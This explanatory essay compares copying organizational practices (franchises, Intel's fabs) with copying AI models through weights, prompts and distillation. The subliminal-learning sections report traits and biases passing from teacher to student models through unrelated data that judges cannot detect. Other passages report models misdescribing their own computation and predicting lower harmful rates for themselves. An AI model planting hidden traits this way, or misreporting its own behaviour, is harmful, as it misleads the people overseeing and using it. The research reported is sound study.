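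*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models how the number of elements in a successful strategy and the interactions among them can protect it from imitators. If every feature contributed separately to the result, a copy with one error would perform almost as well as the original, and staff could fix the features one at a time and watch the results improve. When features interact, staff lose this guidance. At the harbor depot, early fault reports save no time unless the mechanics use them to order parts, and ordering early helps little if the supplier delivers only once a week. If staff tried each change alone, they might conclude that none of them worked.

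In the extreme case, where nothing works until all 50 features are right and each could be set in two ways, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion and too many for any firm to try. With a template, staff can check the copy against the original in 50 comparisons, one for each feature. If this lets them find and correct nine errors out of ten, the chance that a given feature is still wrong falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that the whole copy works rises from 36% to about 90%.

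Intel engineers once found a subtle fault in the fine metal lines on the company's chips. Because the new factory had copied the process so closely, they only had to review the few exceptions they had allowed and look for copying mistakes. They soon had two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that someone had made a typing error while entering a process recipe. Intel estimated that finding the error would have taken many weeks under its old approach, because deliberate changes to the process would have added many more possible causes.

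Comparing a copy with the original reveals only the differences that people think to look for and can measure. Software can check a copied file, such as a model's weights, digit by digit, but nobody has a complete list of the features to check in a depot or a chip factory.

Access to the original also gives a firm an advantage over its competitors. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, argued that rivals can imitate a simple strategy as easily as its owner can replicate it, while neither can copy a highly intricate one. The owner has the greatest advantage at moderate complexity, provided it has better information than the imitator. The formula above illustrates this roughly, though it is much simpler than Rivkin's model. Suppose the owner copies each feature correctly 99% of the time and a rival 95%. With two features, the owner gets both right about 98% of the time and the rival about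 90%. With 50 features, the figures for copying all of them correctly are about 61% and 8%. With 500, even the owner succeeds less than 1% of the time.

### Whether to adapt early or late

Jensen and Szulanski's 2004 study of 122 transfers found that adapting a practice to its new surroundings increased stickiness, although they, like many managers, had expected adaptation to make transfer easier. Their questionnaire makes the result hard to interpret. Some questions asked how far the recipient's version differed from the source's, while others asked whether the recipient had made unnecessary changes, ignored expert advice, or been forced by its environment to make changes it had not foreseen. As in Szulanski's 1996 survey, some of the link may therefore come from overlap between the questions. Causation can also run the other way, when a recipient changes a practice because it cannot make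 the original version work. The study also did not measure whether the adapted practices performed better in the long run.

The timing of changes may matter more than their number. *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2006) used a quasi-experiment in an international franchise to examine what happens when firms adapt a practice in advance. The traditional view assumes a firm can modify a practice and then fine-tune it without consulting a working example. The alternative view is that the firm should get a close copy working first.

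According to BYU Marriott's *When innovation hurts*, Jensen studied "master licensees" of the business-services chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 23 countries. These licensees had bought the right to build networks of franchises, and the company gave them a 52-week plan for doing so. Jensen concluded that licensees who changed things before they understood the business could not innovate successfully, and that headquarters' knowledge was more important than local knowledge, at least at first.

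This makes sense because a licensee who changes the plan immediately has nothing to compare disappointing results with. The cause could be the change, a mistake in copying the rest of the plan, or a lack of customers. A business that departs from the standard may also find it harder to use the chain's shared systems and get help from other outlets. But the licensees were not randomly assigned to follow or alter the plan. Those who altered it may have faced harder markets to begin with, so their networks might have grown slowly anyway.

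The largest study, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012) by Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen, looked at departures from the standard and outlet survival within a large franchise organization. The article shares its main title with Rivkin's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives details from a 2007 version of the research. That version covered nearly 2,500 US outlets that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services and had opened between 1991 and 2001. Headquarters recommended 12 standard products and specified what share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least.

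The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales differed from this mix. An outlet one standard deviation away from the recommended mix was about twice as likely to fail, even after they allowed for its size, past growth, nearby competitors and changes of ownership. An outlet that earned an unusually large share of its revenue from products not on the list was also about twice as likely to fail.

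Only 111 outlets (between 4% and 5%) closed, so most of those that departed from the standard must have survived. The researchers recognized that an outlet's sales mix might reflect local demand rather than its owner's decision. They argued that selling unlisted products was more likely to be deliberate, and outlets with an unusual mix tended to sell more of these products. But an owner whose shop is already failing may start selling other things in desperation. The researchers had no cost data, so they could not tell whether the surviving outlets that had adapted were more or less profitable than the others.

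### When copies have to differ

Some adaptation is unavoidable. Intel had to allow for different electrical voltages and frequencies in Europe. A company that opens a branch abroad must obey local employment law, and one that sells shampoo in India may need to offer smaller, cheaper packets. *How Much to Copy?* used a computer simulation to study how many of another firm's practices an imitator should adopt. The best number varied with how similar the firms and their circumstances were, how strongly the practices depended on one another, and how long the imitator could wait for results.

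The evidence against adaptation does not rule out changes of this kind. Jensen and Szulanski's 2004 measure combined necessary changes with needless ones. The outlets in the 2012 study all operated in one country under one brand, so it provides little evidence about what a chain should do where laws or customers' habits differ greatly.

A firm can still limit the risk by making only the necessary changes, recording them, and postponing the rest. It can sometimes test a necessary change at the original site first. For example, if a new city requires the rental company to wash excavators before putting them back on the road, the northern depot could add washing to its own routine and see whether it still gets machines ready in a day. The new depot would then have a working example that includes washing.

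Deciding which changes are necessary requires some understanding of both the practice and the place. Szulanski, Jensen and Lee (2003), in *Adaptation of Know-how for Cross-border Transfer*, considered both in a five-year study of franchising know-how transferred from the United States to Israel. A local manager may know that customers dislike a certain procedure but not what else depends on it, while headquarters may know what depends on it but not that customers dislike it. Waiting to make changes is also risky, because if customers in the new country do want something different, an outlet that follows the original plan for a year may run out of money before it is allowed to change.

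### What close copying cannot supply

Copying lets an organization use a practice before understanding it, but the organization may need that understanding when conditions change. If a machine used at the original site is discontinued, copying the template won't reveal which of the machine's properties a replacement must share. Every site has the same problem, so someone has to experiment to find out. Intel also warned against using Copy Exactly to develop new technology, because its strict discipline would discourage the creativity that development requires.

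A close copy also reproduces the original's faults. Intel's engineers found the same known weaknesses in the new factory as on the development line. They saw this as an advantage, because they had no new problems to distract them and both sites could work on the old ones. Copying a fault that nobody had noticed would be much less welcome.

People are harder to copy than equipment. Intel listed the quality of maintenance work among the hard-to-measure influences on its results. New staff still have to practice, and to reach what Nelson and Winter called a truce over conflicting interests within the organization.

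A faithful copy can also drift from the standard after it opens. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* used ten years of monthly data on thousands of American outlets of a large franchise chain. Where the chain's area offices opened new outlets faster, existing outlets in the same area followed the required routines less closely. The effect was weaker in areas whose managers had more relevant experience. The proposed explanation is that managers who are opening new outlets have less attention for monitoring existing ones. In an earlier study of restaurant chains, quoted in the paper, a Hardee's district manager estimated that opening one restaurant had taken more than half her time for several weeks, while she was also responsible for several others.

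The original site also has to keep working, at least until the copy does. If the northern depot closes or reorganizes while a new depot is still struggling, the new depot's staff can no longer go back and check what they missed.

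## What copying a model's weights transfers

Staff who copy a working depot can reproduce features that nobody understands, but they have to find and check those features one at a time. A firm that copies an AI model avoids most of this work, because the model's weights are numbers in a file and a computer can duplicate all of them. Not knowing what the weights encode, or being unable to explain it, does not by itself prevent the firm from copying them.

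A training program, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. It runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to make the desired output more likely. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, acknowledges that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. This lack of understanding does not prevent them from copying a model perfectly.

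A model with 70 billion weights, each taking up two bytes, fills a file of 140 gigabytes. If each weight had a one in a billion chance of being copied wrongly, the copy would contain about 70 errors on average. To catch such errors, a computer calculates a short value, called a hash, from the contents of each file. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the computer copies the file again.

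Copying a model's weights is certain to reproduce only the file. The same weights may perform differently with other software or in another harness, and they do not include what an agent has recorded in its memory since training.

### Three ways to pass on what a model can do

A model's behavior depends on its weights and on what it is processing. Let

P(y | s, x; W)

be the probability that a model with weights W gives response y when it receives prompt s and task x. If a second site copies both W and s, these probabilities stay the same for every possible task, including tasks that nobody has thought to test.

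If the second site copies the prompt but uses another model, s stays the same and W changes. Suppose the kitchenware wholesaler moves its invoice agent to a model from a different developer. The prompt still requires the accounts manager to approve any mismatch, but the new model doesn't treat a missing delivery date as a mismatch, as the old one did. Nobody wrote a rule about dates because nobody had noticed how broadly the old model applied the word. Like other instructions, a prompt conveys only what its writer thought to include, and its effect depends on what the recipient can already do with it.

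The third way is to train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers call this distillation. If the teacher gives responses y₁ to yₙ to tasks x₁ to xₙ, a program adjusts the student's weights V to reduce

L(V) = −[log P(y₁ | x₁; V) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ; V)]

The loss L falls as the student assigns more probability to the teacher's responses. Distillation resembles apprenticeship, since the student learns from examples instead of an explanation. The formula covers only the n tasks in the training set, so a student can match the teacher on all of them and still differ from the teacher on other tasks.

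Developers can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. In this method, called soft-label distillation, the student learns how likely the teacher was to choose each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In hard-label distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher produced. If the invoice agent has a 70% chance of paying a doubtful bill and a 30% chance of querying it, one response may show only that it paid, whereas the probabilities also show how likely it was to query the bill. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the two methods in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that soft labels passed on a teacher's preferences more consistently and with less training. However, an outsider may not have access to the teacher's probabilities.

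### Skills that models misdescribe

The difference between copying and telling matters partly because models don't always describe accurately what they do. Anthropic's researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

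Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. If so, nothing in training forces its explanations to match how it calculates. Similarly, Polanyi's cyclist rides well while holding a mistaken theory of balance.

This is good evidence that a model can perform a task it describes incorrectly, but it covers only one simple skill in a small, outdated model. The tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of its results may be artifacts of the tools.

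Other studies have found models more informative about themselves. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models could sometimes describe behaviors they had learned through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable unless developers train for it, and tries to improve it by training a small set of additional weights that make a model report what it has learned. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when their behavior changed.

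Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set a harder test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 model configurations from six developers behaved in nine evaluations, and asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, broken down by academic subject. A model that can accurately describe its own behavior should be able to predict in which subjects it does this most.

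The models predicted their own behavior hardly better than chance. When they were given only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. Seeing the exact questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. The models seem to have relied on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Where a high rate was harmful, they also predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

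The newest models in the study did not do detectably better, although the data could not rule out a small improvement. There was enough to know about individual models in at least some of the evaluations. In those where models followed or broke a company's policies, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

Models may still have some knowledge of themselves despite these results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some access to their own policies that other models lack. The difference may lie in the type of question. Blandfort and Pawar suggested that a feature of a single response is present in the computation that produces it, while a rate across many situations exists only as a tendency in the weights. Even accurate answers may not show that a model has inside access, because a similar model can sometimes predict the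 behavior equally well without it, a problem that *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also raises. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a model to have registered a fact about its internal state before reporting it. Otherwise, a model that researchers have made obsessed with some topic might discover the obsession by reading its own last few sentences.

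Whether a model can describe its own habits matters little to a firm that copies the weights, because the copy has the same habits either way. It matters a lot to a firm that is changing models. If a wholesaler asks its old agent to write handover notes for the new one, the notes may repeat the rules in the prompt but omit the agent's unusual habits or get them wrong. A better way to find those habits would be to test the new model on several hundred past invoices and compare its decisions with the old agent's.

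### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs can pass on more than anyone intended. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the responses that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on them without telling it about cats. They then ask the student to name its favorite animal.

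*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with a model of about 7 billion weights. The model chose the cat 3.1% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output on a number task is a + b, and its tendency to answer "cat" is a. A developer creates a teacher by raising a to 1, which also raises its output on the number task to 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 then trains to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student's output now matches the teacher's, and its tendency to answer "cat" has risen to 0.5, although it trained only on the number task.

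The trait passes on because the student, like the teacher, uses the same weight for both tasks. If a differently built student used one pair of weights for numbers and a third weight for cats, the same training would not affect its answers about animals. In real models, what each weight does depends on the starting values and all the training since. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. They did not find transfer between models with different starting weights.

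Tang and colleagues have since found that a shared starting model helps greatly but is not necessary. Their main experiments used number sequences and measured the share of students that chose the target animal more often than every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same model, the share was 97%, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share was 19%, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Sharing a model gave no consistent advantage when students trained on soft labels. Those students could learn from the teacher's raised probabilities for animal words, even though the training text never mentioned the animal.

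Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its preference. Nief and colleagues found transfer only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer by retraining all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them. Most of these experiments test preferences for animals. They do not show that a student could learn a complicated skill, such as auditing a company's accounts, from lists of numbers.

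### Unnoticed faults

Copying a model's weights exactly transfers all of its faults along with its skills, whereas Polanyi's apprentice may pick up only some of a master's bad habits. The copy includes faults that appear only in rare circumstances, and the developer cannot leave out a fault that nobody has found.

Identical faults also make copies less reliable at checking each other's work. Suppose one agent examines invoices and a second reviews its work, and each misses 5% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. If the second agent is a copy of the first with the same prompt, it may miss most of the same errors, and together they could still miss close to 5%. Varying the prompt may help, and so may the randomness with which models often choose among likely responses. A different model would probably be a better reviewer. However, shared faults are easier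 to fix once someone finds them, because a correction that works for one copy will probably work for the rest.

With distillation, faults may be harder to trace. A firm that trains a cheaper model on an older one's reports might first have staff remove anything objectionable from them. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a student model acquires its teacher's bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to human readers or to a model acting as judge. Testing the student afterward can also miss the problem if the test uses a different prompt from the training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. About 98% of its answers about animals mentioned wolves under that prompt, compared with about 1% under its usual prompt, which called it Qwen.

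### Szulanski's nine barriers

Szulanski's survey covered units staffed by people. The table below applies his nine barriers to a unit that uses an AI model for its work and has to pass the practice on. The entries are inferences from the evidence above and from how models work, not survey results.

| Barrier | Recipient has the same weights and prompts | Recipient is a different model | Recipient is a human team |
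|---|---|---|---|
| Causal ambiguity | Does little harm at first, because the copy includes features that nobody can identify | The prompt may work only because of quirks in the old model | The old model's explanation may not match what it does |
| Unproven practice | Past results are good evidence, if conditions are similar | The new model needs its own tests | Staff need proof that people can get the same results |
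| Source lacks motivation | The model does no teaching, but its owner must agree to share it | The owner may withhold outputs or probabilities | The people who run the model need time and a reason to help |
| Source seems unreliable | The recipient can test the copy directly | Training data may carry faults that reviewers cannot see | Staff have good reason to doubt the model's account of itself |
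| Recipient lacks motivation | The copy has no old method to defend, but local managers may refuse to use it | Habits from earlier training may conflict with the prompt | Staff may resist an outside method, or one that threatens their jobs |
| Lack of absorptive capacity | None, for abilities that depend only on the weights and prompts | Depends on what the model can already do | Depends on skills, vocabulary and experience |
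| Lack of retentive capacity | Weights do not fade with disuse, but the firm must keep access to them | Later training may alter what the model learned | People forget, leave and need retraining |
| Barren organization | Units need little contact to copy files, but someone must approve and pay for it | Someone needs time to rewrite prompts and run tests | Units need time together and must be able to admit problems |
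| Arduous relationship | Hardly affects the copying itself | Makes it harder to compare results and trace differences | Makes it harder to ask the many questions that learning requires |

Sharing weights and prompts makes the greatest difference to absorptive capacity, which had the largest weight in Szulanski's survey, because a recipient identical to the source can use whatever the source could use. But his survey covered transfers between people and did not measure how often a manager would refuse to install a model that works, so subtracting the weight of absorptive capacity from his results would not give a valid forecast.

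Copying a model only postpones the problem of causal ambiguity, which is not knowing which parts of a practice produce its results. Many firms pay to use a developer's model without possessing its weights. If the developer withdraws the model, these firms have to move their prompts to another one, and only then do they find out which parts of their practice depended on the old model. A firm that uses the same model at 50 sites will face this problem at all of them at once.

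### Collins's three kinds and language models

Copying a model's weights transfers the relational knowledge it acquired in training. The laser builders did not know to ask about the length of a wire. If a model learned that detail in training, every copy can use it, even if nobody thinks to ask. Copying does not transfer secrets that their holders kept out of the training data. A prompt written for another model is more like a conversation between two laboratories, because its author may leave out what the recipient needs.

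Collins defined somatic knowledge by the limits of human bodies and brains, so the term does not strictly apply to a language model. The nearest parallel in a language model is mental addition, which the model can do without accurately explaining how. A model that controls a robot comes closer, because its weights might let an identical robot balance immediately but work badly in one with longer legs.

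Collins also held that building a machine to do a task makes the knowledge explicit. In his reply to Henry and Lowney, he explained that nobody would build a machine unless they could use and interpret it. But people use language models every day without being able to interpret most of what happens inside them. A firm can therefore mechanize a skill, and copy the machine, without making the skill any more explicit.

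Collective knowledge is more contentious, because Collins believed that people acquire it only by living in a society. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, written after the arrival of ChatGPT, Collins (2024) granted that language models had brought startling improvements in handling language and might keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. But he argued that this is not the same as socialization. Children grow up among people who teach them, among other things, to care whether what they say is true. In his view, models produce fabrications as fluently as facts because they have had no such upbringing.

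The strongest reply is that text contains a great deal of social knowledge. Novels, complaints, advice columns and arguments record how people judge one another, and a model trained on them can often identify rude remarks without having taken part in social life. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which does not address Collins, compares these models to writing, print and libraries because they give people access to what others have created. It also compares them to markets and bureaucracies because they reorganize what they give access to. On that view, the knowledge comes from society, as Collins insists, but a model can still pass it on.

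Collins's own standards partly support the reply. He wrote in 2011 that if he can ride a bicycle, he knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. He refused to extend this to machines because they do not share human social life. That may be a good reason not to say that a model knows anything, but it does not determine what a copy of it can do. Developers have also trained models to make many social judgments without the scientific explanation of social life that he thought a genius might one day supply.

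His account of fabrication is also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declined to answer by default, and that recognizing a name suppressed this default. When Claude recognized a name but had no other information about the person, the default could still be suppressed, and Claude made something up. Developers may be able to improve this mechanism without giving the model a human upbringing. Collins could reply that a well-brought-up person would still notice the difference between recognizing a name and knowing the facts, and care about it.

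The reply to Collins is most convincing for conventions that many people have written about. It gives much less reason to expect a model to know how a particular accounts department treats late invoices, or which complaints its manager takes seriously. Text also records the past, so a model with fixed weights will gradually fall behind as society changes, even if a firm copies the weights exactly.

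### How much of Patel's claim this supports

Patel imagined a million copies of an AI engineer with their tacit knowledge intact. If such an engineer existed and its knowledge were in its weights, every copy would have that knowledge, because copying weights requires no teaching or explanation. The millionth copy would be as good as the first. The argument does not show how a developer would first get a celebrated programmer's judgment into the weights. That would depend on training and on how much of the judgment shows in what the programmer has written or done.

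Patel also made a stronger claim about combining what the copies learn. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a central AI sends out specialized, distilled versions of itself and absorbs what they have learned through explicit summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. He expected this to preserve "every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies," but evidence from current models gives little support for that. A summary can include only what a model can report, and models often describe their own habits poorly. Distillation can lose skills that the training examples do not show and pass on unwanted traits. Even training a model to describe itself can change its behavior, as happened when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. Each model was then partly describing how it had behaved before the fine-tuning.

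## Why the same weights and prompts can perform differently elsewhere

The wholesaler's second warehouse may install the invoice agent with exactly the same weights and prompt as the first. But the agent also depends on the machines and software that run the model and handle its output.

### From prompt to action

Suppose the same bill for 420 plates arrives at both warehouses. At each one, the harness collects the prompt, the bill and any relevant notes from the agent's memory. A program called a chat template joins them into one text, with markers that show where each message begins and ends. A server runs the model on this text, usually alongside other users' requests, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a setting called temperature is zero, the server always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks more randomly. It adds the token to the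 text and repeats these steps until the response is complete. If the response contains a request to look up an order, the software must recognize it as a request to use a tool and check that the agent has permission before the harness can run the search.

The two installations can differ at any of these steps. One server may round numbers differently, one template may leave out a marker, or one harness may discard old messages sooner. The second warehouse's order system may count boxes instead of plates, so the agent reports a false mismatch. The agent's account there may also lack permission to clear payments. Staff won't find these differences if they compare only the model files.

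### Why responses vary without random sampling

The same request often gets different responses even at temperature zero, where they should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open-weight model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different responses. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

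The variation begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response continues from different text.

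The researchers traced the variation in responses to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many it combines depends on how busy it is. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, so one user's response can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, but when the researchers repeated the same multiplication on the same chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

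The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new method, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Results may still change with a different chip or software version.

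The experiment counted differences in wording rather than mistakes, and both birthplaces are correct. The same variation occurs at a single site from one hour to the next, so copying does not cause it. But it makes copies harder to check. If the two warehouses treat the same doubtful bill differently, staff have to repeat the test before they can blame the installation.

### The same open weights at different hosts

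Larger differences appeared when several companies ran the same model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to them. After users complained about unreliable tool use, Moonshot sent 4,000 test requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* uses two measures. One is the share of tool requests that follow the required format. The other, the F₁ score, shows how far a host's copy uses tools on the same occasions as Moonshot's:

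F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

Here P is the share of the host's tool requests that Moonshot's copy also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's requests that the host's copy also made. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% in repeated tests because the tests allowed some random sampling, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80%. The results below are for one version of the model on November 15, 2025.

| Host or serving software | Tool requests | In the correct format | F₁ score |
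|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

If a job needs five tool requests and each has a 72% chance of being formatted correctly, all five will be correct only about 19% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the harness never retries, though many harnesses can. Moonshot competes with these hosts and used its own service as the standard, but it published the testing program and half the test requests, so others can check its work. Hosts may have fixed their problems since the tests.

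Such problems can have small causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one engineer's attempt to fix one in vLLM, which is free software for running models. In the first test, Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid tool requests on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was that vLLM did not pass on a setting that adds a marker at the start of the model's turn. Without the marker, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray code, and it rejected otherwise valid requests when the model copied a slightly different label format from earlier messages. Moonshot's service avoided these rejections by automatically correcting old labels before they reached the model, but this step was not part of the weights.

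After the engineer and Moonshot's staff fixed the software, the number of valid requests rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model called tools that were not available. Moonshot's service had a component that prevented this, but vLLM did not yet have one. The weights did not change, so the model's performance had depended on details of the surrounding software, much as the early lasers depended on the length of a wire.

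Moonshot AI later found widespread differences between hosts and traced many poor test scores to incorrect settings, including temperature. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* concludes that "open-sourcing a model is only half the battle." The company began giving hosts early access to new models and published a set of checks that takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

### Faults in one provider's service

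Even a developer can fail to reproduce its own model's performance. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to provide the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's platform, the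 share peaked at 0.18%. These figures are for misdirected requests, not wrong answers, and Anthropic did not measure how much worse the responses were.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third had been hidden by a workaround for a different problem. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, and the hidden fault began to affect responses.

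The workaround was useful for a reason nobody knew, so its removal is a good example of causal ambiguity inside a software company. Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A firm that checks a copied agent with a few sample tasks could easily miss similar problems.

### What a harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test AI models. A model must work out the rules without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

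The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction to condense a long history and make room for more. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so changing the harness still made a difference of about 36 percentage points. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

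Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move and eventually lost the record of its early moves. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later model support OpenAI's explanation.

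Neither result measures how much an ordinary organization would lose by moving an agent. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness simple so that it can compare models from different developers, whereas a firm opening a second site would normally install the harness it already uses. The games also reward remembering what earlier moves revealed, and an agent that checks one invoice at a time needs to remember less. A long dispute with a supplier would be more comparable, because the wholesaler's agent would have to remember why it rejected an earlier explanation.

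### Moving a prompt to another model

A firm that changes models can keep its prompt, but it tested that prompt on the old model. Researchers often study this with automatic prompt optimization, in which a program tries many wordings and keeps those that score best on one model. They then try the winning prompt on other models.

Moving a prompt to another model can have a small effect on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimized prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. The recipients' accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% from their normal level, and they gave the same answer as before to about 90% of the questions. Borrowed prompts did better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used 559 chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers, 31 improved the recipient's accuracy, 16 reduced it and two made no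 difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, but the prompt that helped its own model most made five other models worse.

How well a prompt works depends heavily on what the model receiving it can do with the instructions. *PMPO* (2025) asked models whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. A Llama model with 8 billion weights got 86% right with a prompt optimized for a 32-billion-weight model and 80% with a prompt optimized for itself. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights got 58% right with the larger model's prompt and 77% with its own. The study suggests that small models struggle with complex or wordy instructions, a limitation that resembles a human recipient's lack of absorptive capacity.

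Very short prompts can also fail to transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt down to what one model needed, then tested the shortened prompt on five others. Prompts shortened for a Gemma model averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other models, while the prompt shortened for a Qwen model worked on none of them.

Words may leave out part of what a model has learned. A soft prompt is a set of trained numbers that a developer adds to a model's input in place of written instructions. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved soft prompts between versions of a model that finds objects in pictures. The soft prompts became less effective, but on 18 of 20 datasets they still worked better than the original model's written description of its soft prompt.

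The simplest fix is to optimize the prompt again on the new model. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts optimized for two other models increased a small Qwen model's variety on creative tasks by only 64–67% as much as prompts optimized for it. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped other models too, but by less. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) proposes a more cautious fix that starts from the old prompt and corrects the new model's mistakes while keeping the instructions that still work. For soft prompts, *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training a small converter between the two models.

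### When a developer retires a model

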